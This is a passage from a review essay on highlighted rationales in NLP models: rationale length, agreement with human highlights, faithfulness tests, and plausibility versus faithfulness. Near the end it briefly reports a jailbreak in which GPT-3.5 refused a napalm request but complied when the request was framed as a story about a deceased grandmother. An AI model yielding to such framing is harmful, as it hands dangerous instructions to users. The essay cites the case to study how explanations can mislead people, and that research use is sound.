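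The results of Tropeano and colleagues are easier to interpret within a dataset than between datasets. When they compare rationales covering 10% and 50% of the same texts, only the rationale length changes. Between tweets and the encyclopedia passages in BoolQ, the text length, the task and the share of the text that people highlighted all change too. Brandl and Eberle's comparison of short film reviews with long news articles has a similar problem, since the prompts also gave different instructions about length. The beer reviews avoid most of this problem. Each model explains the same reviews at all three lengths, and the reviews average 126 to 128 tokens for every aspect, so text length can't explain why the best rationale length differs between appearance and palate.

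## Do people understand or believe short rationales less?

Short rationales agree less with human annotations because they leave out words that annotators highlighted, but readers may not need all of those words. Only experiments with readers can show whether people learn less from short rationales or find them less convincing.

In the main experiment on length, Shen and colleagues had people guess the sentiment of film reviews from rationales of different lengths. The experiment measured understanding but not belief, since nobody rated how convincing the rationales were.

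### How LimitedInk fixes the length

LimitedInk, the model used in the experiment, is a select-then-predict model. Many earlier models of this type select or reject each token separately, so the number of selected tokens can vary. LimitedInk makes k draws from a single distribution over all the tokens in the text. Each draw gives one token a value near 1 and the others values near 0, and each token keeps its highest value from the k draws.

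Two draws can land on the same token, which would make the rationale too short. Training therefore includes a penalty:

$\lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - \hat{m} \rVert$

Here m_i is the value for token i. The first term favours unbroken phrases, as in the model of Lei and colleagues. The second term sorts the values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target m̂ of n − k zeros followed by k ones. For a 12-token text and k = 4, the target is eight zeros followed by four ones. A selection of six tokens differs from the target in two places, so this term adds 2λ₂ to the penalty.

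As with the beer reviews, each rationale length required a separate model, so Shen and colleagues trained five, for lengths from 10% to 50% of the text.

### The experiment with readers

Shen and colleagues chose 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For each review, they prepared a LimitedInk rationale and a random control at all five lengths. The control consisted of random spans of text that matched LimitedInk's rationales in total length and average number of spans. Readers saw only the selected text. Ellipses of random length replaced the rest, so readers couldn't tell how long the review was. They guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

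A reader who saw several versions of the same review could gradually piece it together, so Shen and colleagues showed each worker only one version of each review. They divided 200 workers into ten groups, five for LimitedInk and five for the control, and divided the reviews into 20 batches of five. Each group saw the same version of a given review, and each batch included all five lengths. One group might see the first review at 10% and the second at 20%, while another saw the first at 20% and the second at 30%. Of the 200 workers, 110 took part, and they completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned sets of five reviews.

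When rationales were 10% of the text, readers' accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk and 0.63 with random spans. Readers were also no more confident with LimitedInk. Accuracy improved with longer rationales but leveled off at around 40% of the text. The table shows the share of negative and positive reviews that readers identified correctly at the four longer lengths.

| Length | Negative, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
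|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If half of the 100 reviews were positive, overall accuracy with LimitedInk was about 0.69 at 20% length and 0.81 at both 40% and 50%. By the same calculation, accuracy with random spans rose from 0.63 at 10% to about 0.74 at 50%, although Shen and colleagues saw no apparent trend. Some of the benefit of a longer rationale therefore comes simply from seeing more of the review.

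Most of LimitedInk's advantage over random spans was in negative reviews. At 30% and 50%, it had no advantage in positive reviews. Perhaps random passages from a negative review often describe the plot or mention a strength, so finding the critic's verdict matters more.

LimitedInk's rationales helped readers without closely matching human highlights. When the rationales were 50% of the text, they contained half of the human highlights, which is what a random half of each review would contain on average. Yet readers identified 78% of the negative reviews from these rationales, compared with 63% from random spans.

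### How strong is the result at 10%?

The difference between 0.61 and 0.63 is too small to show that LimitedInk's shortest rationales were worse than random spans. Each figure comes from roughly 585 guesses, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, even treating all the guesses as independent. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares which labels readers chose, not how often they were right.

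In that test, Shen and colleagues coded "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2, and report a standard deviation of 0.71 for LimitedInk and 0.54 for random spans. If every answer were 1 or 2, the standard deviation could not be higher than about 0.5, so the data must include other values. Readers could also report that a review appeared empty, which the instructions attributed to data processing errors. If that answer was coded as 0, the published means and standard deviations imply that about 16% of the LimitedInk answers were "empty", compared with 4% for random spans.

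If those answers also counted as wrong, LimitedInk readers who made a guess were right about 73% of the time, compared with 65% for random spans. These figures depend on two assumptions about the coding. If both hold, the failure at 10% was partly due to blank displays.

The shortest rationales were also long enough to hold several sentences, since ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens and 10% of that is about 77. The result is therefore weak evidence about rationales of two or three words, such as those that Huang and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT.

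Another limit is that readers could succeed at their task without learning anything about the model. The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so readers could work out its label by understanding the review. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one source of rationales. LimitedInk uses BERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind today's chatbots.

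The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that readers needed considerably more than 10% of the text to guess the label of these reviews reliably. Many designers had been using 10 to 30% on the same dataset.

### What a short rationale can leave out

Shen and colleagues suggest that a very short rationale is more likely to miss the main point of a text. In their example, a rationale keeps "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it. This example comes from SST, not from the experiment with readers. They attribute the error to a model that selects each word regardless of its context. LimitedInk's selection method is meant to avoid this, so dropped negation may not explain the poor result at 10%.

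The example also shows a weakness of label guessing as a test. The model correctly predicted that the review was positive. A reader who saw only "life-affirming" would probably guess "positive" and be marked right, while believing the critic had said the opposite of what the critic wrote.

A short rationale can also leave out how the parts of a sentence relate. Shen and colleagues' instructions include a positive review of *Trees Lounge*, which contains the sentence "i liked this movie alot even though it did not reach my expectation". Readers can tell from "even though" which half matters more. A rationale with only the second half would suggest a negative review, while one with only the first half would hide the disappointment.

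Readers may also mistake a character's opinion for the critic's if they don't see the surrounding sentences. The review calls the main character a "loser", quotes him saying so, and mentions that he finds a "love interest". The instructions use this passage as an example of text that should leave readers hesitant, because its negative-sounding and positive-sounding words describe the plot.

The balance of evidence is harder to preserve. The critic complains about a slow start and thinks Buscemi can act better than this, but praises another actor and predicts a good career for the director. A short rationale could quote only the praise or only the complaints, which would be accurate but wouldn't show how much evidence there was on the other side. Even a longer rationale might omit the opposing evidence if the model selects only words that support its label.

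How much this matters depends on what readers think the highlighting is for. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes highlights that summarise everything relevant to a decision from highlights that pick out some influential evidence. A one-sided rationale could be a fair example of the second kind but would mislead a reader who expected a summary. No one has measured how often each of these losses causes a wrong guess in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

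### Passages and scattered words

A rationale can be hard to follow because it is short or because it is fragmented. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) kept the length constant and compared unbroken passages with scattered words. The comparison used 100 film reviews, with rationales of about 30% of the text, and 100 examples from MultiRC, with rationales of about 20%. In MultiRC, readers decide from a passage whether an answer to a question is true.

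Three people saw each rationale. They guessed the label, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the text's readability from 1 to 5. The table includes human highlights, random selections, the model of Lei and colleagues, and FRESH (Jain and colleagues' select-then-predict model).

| Rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: confidence | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
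| Human highlights | 0.99 | 3.44 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Random passage | 0.84 | 3.18 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| Random scattered words | 0.65 | 2.09 | 0.58 | 2.56 |
| Lei and colleagues, passage | 0.88 | 3.39 | 0.57 | 2.90 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 0.84 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 2.45 |
| FRESH, passage | 0.92 | 3.31 | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 3.23 | 0.65 | 2.60 |

For random selections from film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.65 with scattered words to 0.84 with a single passage of the same length. LimitedInk's readers gained about as much when the length went from 10% to 40%. The comparison is rough because Jain and colleagues counted the majority guess of three people. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time.

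Fragmentation mattered less when a model chose the words. Scattered words from FRESH gave an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for its passages, so isolated words can convey a good deal if there are enough of them and they are well chosen. (At 30% of an average film review, there are more than 200.)

Readers were sometimes more confident without being more accurate. On MultiRC, when the model of Lei and colleagues selected passages instead of scattered words, readers were more confident (2.90 compared with 2.45) and found the text much more readable (3.63 compared with 2.19), but they were less accurate (0.57 compared with 0.66). With only 100 examples, the drop in accuracy could be chance.

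Jain and colleagues describe all three measures as aspects of plausibility, but none of them measures whether readers find the rationale a convincing reason for the label. A reader could be certain that a review is negative and still find the highlighted words a poor justification. Chan and colleagues collected user ratings of UNIREX rationales, but to compare methods, not lengths. No study reviewed here varies the length of a highlighted rationale and measures how convincing people find it, so whether people believe short rationales less is an open question.

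### How readers interpret highlighted words

Related experiments show that readers don't judge a word's importance by its highlighting alone. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red, where a darker shade meant greater importance to the model. People rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern beyond the effect of the shade came from the readers or the display.

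The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, as intended, but word length also affected them. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. Word length also affected ratings in two further studies, one with German sentences and one with scores from Integrated Gradients instead of random scores. When they replaced the shading with bars of equal width, the effect of word length disappeared.

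There is weaker evidence that a word's position in the sentence affects ratings. The German study found an effect, but neither English study did. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with English sentences from Wikipedia and again found an effect of word length but not of position.

Readers' own opinions also influenced their ratings. In the first study, participants rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning as more important to the model than neutral words with the same shade. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that they didn't see why it would be important. This suggests that people might discount a faithful rationale that contains an unexpected token, even when the display clearly marks that token as important.

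The shading of nearby words also affects how important a word seems. Using random shades, Jacovi and colleagues found that when two words form a phrase, such as "New York", a strongly shaded first word could make the second seem more important. Unrelated neighbours with a stronger shade made a word seem less important. When the shades came from SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but the effect within phrases came from the word on the right.

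Shortening a rationale could therefore change how people interpret the words that remain. If top-k selection keeps "York" but drops "New", readers may consider "York" less important than if both were highlighted. Schuff and colleagues also found that people judge a word's shade relative to the shades of other words in the sentence, so a word might stand out more when fewer words are highlighted. Both predictions are uncertain because these experiments used graded shades, while most rationales only mark words as selected or not. Participants also rated how important a word seemed, not how convincing the explanation was.

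### Do longer written rationales convince people more?

Studies that compare the length of written rationales with people's judgements don't show a consistent preference for longer or shorter ones. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, used versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write rationales for answers about images. Three people judged whether each rationale supported the answer. Plausible and implausible rationales had similar lengths on two of the three datasets, and on the third the implausible ones tended to be longer. The researchers did not set the lengths, so a model may have written more when it couldn't produce a good reason.

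In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) looked for qualities that predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. They used two collections of responses, mostly to mathematical and logical questions. Three language models and the researchers each scored the responses on 12 qualities, which gives eight combinations of scorer and collection. Completeness was among the five most influential qualities in seven of the eight. Conciseness was among the top five in five combinations, but people were more likely to prefer concise responses in three of those and less likely to in the other two.

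A response can be both concise and complete, because Li and colleagues define conciseness as being as short as possible without losing information. Their results suggest that people care more consistently about missing steps than about extra words, at least in mathematics and logic.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether written rationales change people's minds. For 200 pairs of an everyday question and a possible answer, they had GPT-4o write one rationale supporting the answer and one opposing it. People rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both rationales. A rationale against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one dataset and 1.08 on the other. A rationale for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point.

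The length of the rationale had almost no measurable effect on the human ratings. In a regression, each extra word was associated with a drop of 0.002 to 0.004 points, so 20 extra words would correspond to a drop of less than a tenth of a point. However, the instructions limited GPT-4o to two sentences, so the rationales varied little in length.

It is also unclear what the regression measured. Palta and colleagues describe the outcome in one place as the size of the change in rating and in another as the change itself, with its direction included. If direction was included, longer rationales could have been more persuasive both for and against answers without the regression showing it, because the increases from arguments in favour would offset the decreases from arguments against. In either case, people rated the answers, not the rationales, and a reader can find an argument well made without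 changing their view of the answer.

Hong and Roth also compared written rationales with highlighted evidence, using GPT-5-mini in place of human readers. GPT-5-mini saw an explanation of a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence helped it predict answers much more than naming the most influential token. The table also includes three kinds of written explanation and a combination of sentence and token. It shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly for each of three models.

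| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence plus most influential token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Concise rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Adding the top token to the top sentence lengthened the explanation but reduced the gain for all three models. The reworded evidence was fluent but far less useful than the original sentence. The step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but it differs from the concise rationale in content and timing as well as length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

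Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was also not specific to the model that produced it. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning from Llama 3, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points when predicting Llama 3's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting those of the other two models. Most of the reasoning's value therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

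## Does agreement with people show what the model relied on?

A high agreement score is evidence of what the model relied on only if we assume that the model and the annotators solve the task in the same way. If a sentiment classifier relies on "funny" and "moving", as a person might, an accurate rationale will match the human highlights. If the classifier relies on something else, an accurate rationale won't match them, and a rationale that does match is wrong. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the rationale with the human highlights and doesn't measure the model's behaviour.

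Human highlights may not even show what the annotators relied on. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, points to psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly changed. An annotator who marks the word "funny" may be justifying the label instead of reporting what led to it.

How much a match reveals also depends on how often an unfaithful rationale would match. Suppose that half of all rationales are faithful and that 70% of the faithful ones match the human highlights. If 60% of the unfaithful ones match too, the chance that a matching rationale is faithful is

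$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.54$

This is barely higher than the 0.50 chance before considering the match. If only 10% of unfaithful explanations match, the chance that a matching explanation is faithful is 0.88. Self-explanations are probably closer to the first case, since language models learn from human writing and can often name the words people would name, however they arrived at the label. An attribution method has no access to people's reasons, so it is less likely to match them closely by accident.

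### Masking what models and people point to

Brandl and Eberle measured agreement and faithfulness for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, four open-weight (downloadable) models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of short film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, looked for four signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, using only the texts that a model had classified correctly.

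| Task | Average tokens per text | Kappa with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (English) | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

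Brandl and Eberle attribute much of the variation to the texts. Film reviews contain obvious opinion words, and articles about overtime or violence contain words such as "hours" and "harassment". Evidence that an employer abused someone's vulnerability is harder to locate in particular words. On climate claims, each highlighted word also had to count as supporting or contradicting the claim, which allows more disagreement.

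Gemma 3 had the highest agreement with people on all three tasks. It was also the most accurate on climate claims, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral were better on average at detecting forced labour, so the model whose chosen words best match people's choices doesn't always make the best decisions.

The masking test covered the film reviews and two of the forced-labour signs, abuse of vulnerability and violence. Brandl and Eberle masked the tokens of each self-explanation step by step and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative fell. They did the same with human highlights and with two attribution methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs. Self-explanations were at least as faithful as human highlights, especially over the first 10% of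 tokens masked. LRP did better than gradient × input but worse than self-explanations at finding the first few tokens that mattered.

The comparison between self-explanations and human highlights is reasonably fair because both used a search to find the most damaging order in which to mask the words. The attribution methods had to use their own rankings. If a five-word rationale contains one very influential word, the search masks that word first, whereas an attribution method does so only if it ranked the word first. The test therefore measures whether a self-explanation contains an influential word, but whether an attribution method ranks such a word above all the others.

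The results for abuse of vulnerability are the most informative about agreement. Self-explanations and human highlights overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, yet masking the words in either could strongly affect the model's answer. Brandl and Eberle looked at the most influential 5% of tokens and found that people tended to choose parts of a story, such as "She told me", while the models chose facts and institutions, such as "The Global Slavery Index". Long articles evidently contain several sets of words that can sway a model, and a rationale can include one of them without including the one people chose.

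Attribution methods often selected news agencies' names and fragments of web addresses, as well as the structural markers in the prompt. In the same articles, formatting tokens made up 6 to 32% of the top attribution tokens, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 3% for human highlights. Agreement was low partly because the attribution methods scored the whole prompt, including the instructions, while annotators could highlight only the article.

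An early version of the paper, *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (2024), reached a different conclusion about faithfulness. It used Llama 2 and Mixtral instead of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and had no climate claims. Self-explanations again agreed with people far better than LRP did, but self-explanations, LRP and human highlights were about equally faithful. In that version, Brandl and Eberle masked each rationale all at once, without searching for the most damaging order. The advantage of self-explanations in the later version may therefore come from the search, although the change of models could also have contributed.

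The early version also shows how much the agreement on film reviews depended on length. Without a length limit, a model returned about 80% of the tokens in a review, while people had marked roughly 30%. Brandl and Eberle then told the models in the prompt how much people had highlighted, which partly explains the models' later agreement with people.

### Why earlier work favoured attribution

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that attribution methods produced more faithful rationales than prompting did. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and an older release of Mistral on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, on fact-checking, and on short biographies from which the model had to guess a medical occupation. They masked all the words of a rationale at once and counted how often the model's label changed. A higher rate means the words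 mattered more to the label.

At first this test hardly worked. Mistral classified 31% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about as many as random guessing among three labels would, and masking every word of the input changed none of its answers. Several models gave the same label to more than 80% of the pairs. If a model answers "true" whatever it reads, masking words cannot change its answer, so no choice of words can pass the test. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that such collapsed predictions explain the inconsistent results of earlier faithfulness studies.

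They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on up to 5,000 labelled examples per task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI labels that changed afterwards.

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Self-explanation | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Human highlights | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
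| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the self-explanation had less effect than masking random words. This counts against the self-explanations, but the number of masked words was not always equal. The prompt asked for as many words as people had highlighted, and the models sometimes returned a different number or named words that were not in the input. The procedure capped the number of masked words but couldn't add words when a model gave too few, so it may have masked fewer words for self-explanations than for the other methods.

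The two studies thus differ in several ways that affect the ranking:

- Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models for each task. Brandl and Eberle used newer models as they came, on different tasks.
- Fayyaz and colleagues included texts that the model misclassified. Brandl and Eberle used only correct answers, which avoids some of the problem of collapsed predictions but says nothing about the explanations of mistakes.
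- Fayyaz and colleagues masked everything at once, so a short or badly formatted self-explanation was at a disadvantage. Brandl and Eberle's search for the most damaging order gave self-explanations an advantage.

Neither study settles which source is generally more faithful. A fairer comparison would mask equal numbers of words from the same part of the prompt and give every source the same help with the order.

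Fayyaz and colleagues' results provide a direct test of whether higher agreement with people comes with higher faithfulness, and on the biographies it didn't. The table compares self-explanations with gradient × input after fine-tuning.

| Model | Token F1, self-explanation | Token F1, gradient × input | Labels changed, self-explanation | Labels changed, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 16.8% |
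| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 16.1% | 18.8% |

For Mistral on the biographies, self-explanations and gradient × input agreed equally well with people, but masking the gradient × input words changed almost twice as many labels. For the two Llama models, the self-explanations agreed with people considerably more, but masking their words changed slightly fewer labels. That difference was only about three texts for each Llama model, out of about 100 biographies. On e-SNLI, gradient × input had both the higher agreement and the larger effect for all three models. Choosing the source by agreement alone would therefore have picked the more faithful one on e-SNLI, but the less faithful one for the Llama models on the biographies.

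Fine-tuning Llama 3 to classify e-SNLI pairs raised the agreement of its gradient × input rationales with people's from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, but lowered that of its self-explanations from 0.43 to 0.30. The rise would be expected if the model had started to use the words people use, but the fall is hard to explain if self-explanations reflect what the model relies on. Perhaps training on labels made the model worse at following instructions to explain itself.

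### Do human highlights work for the model?

In Fayyaz and colleagues' fine-tuned models, human highlights had a larger effect than any of the automatic rationales in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and tied for the largest effect in another. This gives some support to the assumption behind the inference, because the models were sensitive to the words people mark after being trained on human labels. But human highlights can have a larger effect than other rationales and still poorly reflect what a particular model relied on.

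*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, by Carton, Rathore and Tan, tested whether classifiers rely on the words people highlight. It used four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The six datasets included film reviews, fact-checking, sentence pairs and Wikipedia comments containing personal attacks. Some highlights failed the test because the annotators had left out relevant text. For a claim about the year in which the album *No Way Out* appeared, they had not highlighted the album's title, and the classifier's confidence fell by 0.995 when it was given only the highlights. In an abusive comment with two insults, they had marked only one, and removing it lowered the classifier's confidence by just 0.001 because the other insult was still there.

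In another case, people had marked sensible words, but those words weren't enough on their own for the classifier. One sentence says a man "sits" on a couch and the other says he is "laying" on it. To a person, those two words show the contradiction. Removing them lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.999, and keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998, so its prediction depended on both the words and their surroundings.

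The same human highlights scored differently depending on the classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier overall, yet in five of the six datasets the highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). But the highlights were more comprehensive for RoBERTa. Removing them lowered its confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average and affected the simpler classifiers much less. One set of highlights can't accurately describe what all four classifiers relied on.

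Some of these differences come from the classifiers' default answers. In the comments dataset, people highlighted nothing if they saw no attack. For one harmless comment, the classifier's confidence in "no attack" fell by only 0.029 when it received this empty rationale, which counts as excellent sufficiency for an explanation with no words in it. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, the drop in confidence when the classifier receives no text at all:

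$\text{null difference} = m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$

They measure both tests against this baseline. For the empty rationale, the drop in confidence and the null difference are both 0.029, so their ratio is 1, the worst possible result for sufficiency. The collapsed models that Fayyaz and colleagues encountered are an extreme case, because removing all the text did not change the label and there was nothing for a rationale to explain.

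A low sufficiency score may also mean that the classifier isn't used to reading fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on human highlights alone, its accuracy on highlights improved in four of the six datasets, and by a large margin on sentence pairs. The highlights contained useful information that a classifier trained on full texts couldn't extract. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In two datasets, showing RoBERTa only the highlights lowered its confidence by nearly the same amount, but its accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

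Carton and colleagues then moved random words from the highlights back into the rest of the text and repeated both tests. In film reviews and abusive comments, the remaining highlights still supported the prediction, and the moved words were enough to restore the model's confidence when added to the rest of the text. The highlights in these datasets were redundant, with many words that could each support the prediction. In sentence pairs, the highlights no longer supported the prediction after losing a few words, but those words did little to restore confidence when added to the rest of the text, because the highlighted words worked only in combination.

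Carton and colleagues conclude that human highlights "may not be simply treated as gold standard". A low agreement score can mean that the rationale doesn't show what the model relied on, that the model works differently from people, or that the annotators left relevant text out of their highlights.

### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Faithfulness can change while agreement with people stays much the same, as Tropeano and colleagues found when they removed attention layers from language models. Studies of written rationales also show that convincing explanations can be wrong about the model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to change individual concepts in a question, measured how much each change affected the answer, and compared the results with the concepts the explanation implied were influential. Some explanations hid the influence of social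 bias, and some explanations for medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the decision.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across language models. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of written rationales on six aspects, such as clarity, using human-written rationales as a reference. The sample was small, and the correlation may only reflect greater ability, since larger models generally wrote better rationales. Even if the correlation is reliable across models, a reader couldn't use it to judge whether a particular explanation is faithful.

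### Is plausibility worth measuring?

Much of the case for plausibility rests on what people want from an explanation. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but an explanation that faithfully described this would teach the student nothing. The student needs to see the working, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

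Highlights can be useful for a similar reason. Suppose a fact-checking model labels a claim as true and highlights a sentence from an encyclopedia. A reader can check whether the sentence supports the claim. The check is valid even if the model reached its verdict some other way. The highlight is then evidence about the claim, and human highlights are a sensible standard for it. Wang also values plausible accounts for communicating possible reasons and suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test.

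The objections are to treating a plausible explanation as information about the model. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists blood cell counts and serotonin levels as the reasons, but the model relied on the number of days since the last appointment. A doctor who finds the listed reasons medically plausible may accept the prediction without further checks, whereas a strange explanation would have made the doctor look more closely.

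In their other example, GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions for making napalm and highlighted "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When the same request came inside a story about a deceased grandmother, the model complied, although the word "napalm" was still there. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal wasn't based on that word, but the word may have mattered and the story may have overridden it. Either way, a user who saw only the two highlighted words would have wrongly expected the model to refuse both requests.

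Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to pursuing plausibility at all. People ask for an explanation to understand a decision, while a system optimised for plausibility produces explanations that justify it. Understanding and justification conflict most when the decision is wrong. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A select-then-predict model with a selector trained on human highlights wrongly labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. People would avoid giving that reason, so the selector learns to select "disappointed" instead, which hides the prejudice by making the error look like an innocent mistake.

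Training on human highlights rewards a model for naming reasons that people find acceptable. Choosing between explanation methods by their agreement with people similarly favours those reasons. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has learned to rely on a stray space before the full stop. A method that highlighted the space would score zero for agreement, while one that highlighted "funny" and "moving" would score well. A developer who chose the higher-scoring method would discard the one that could find the bug.

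Measuring whether explanations help people with a task doesn't show what the model relied on either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. The explanations would be useful but false, because the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

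Wang separates three things a language model might do with a human choice: predict it, produce a plausible reason for it, and explain it. A result is evidence of explanation only if a weaker system couldn't have produced it, for example a system that predicts the choice and then makes up a suitable reason. For rationales, the weaker system would be something like Chan and colleagues' word-picking network, which reached high agreement with people although nothing tied its word choices to the classifier's behaviour. By Wang's standard, high agreement shows that a model can name the words people would name, but showing that it reports what it relied on requires evidence from changes to the input or to the model.

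The two positions are compatible as long as researchers say what they are measuring. Agreement with people is a reasonable measure of whether highlights point readers to relevant evidence, but it gives little reason to believe that the model used that evidence.

### What a faithful highlight leaves out

Even if a rationale passes every test and contains exactly the words the model relied on, it doesn't show how the model combined them. For example, one simple sentiment classifier might add up word scores of −2 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Another might give "good" and "bad" the same scores as the first but reverse the sign of a word's score when the word follows "not".

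| Text | Adds scores | Reverses after "not" |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −3 | +1 |

Both classifiers label "not good" negative with the same score, and each relies on both words, so "not, good" is a faithful rationale for either of them. But a reader can't tell from the rationale how either classifier would label "not bad", and would be wrong about one of them if they assumed that both handle negation correctly.

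Highlighting words by importance works best when each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and note that many tests of faithfulness depend on it. In Brandl and Eberle's masking test on long articles, the models' preference for the correct answer sometimes fell sharply and then recovered as more words were masked, so the assumption seems to fail there. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

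Some methods score pairs of words rather than single words. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting each occurrence shows that the name mattered, while scoring the pair can show that the match mattered. The pair score is more informative, but it doesn't show how the model used the match.

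A select-then-predict model is supposed to choose words first and then decide based on them, but the selector may already have made the decision and chosen words, or even positions in the text, that signal it to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by training a separate classifier to guess such models' outputs from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For film reviews, it guessed the output of Lei and colleagues' design correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained information about the label, though the predictor may not have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead predicting from the full text first, then selecting words that lead the model to the same prediction when it sees them alone. Such a rationale is meant to show only that the selected words support the decision, which can be checked.

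A mathematical example shows how much can be missing even when nothing is hidden. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, discuss the text that language models write before giving an answer, and compare it with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The program gets the next number, 42, by multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the results:

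$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$

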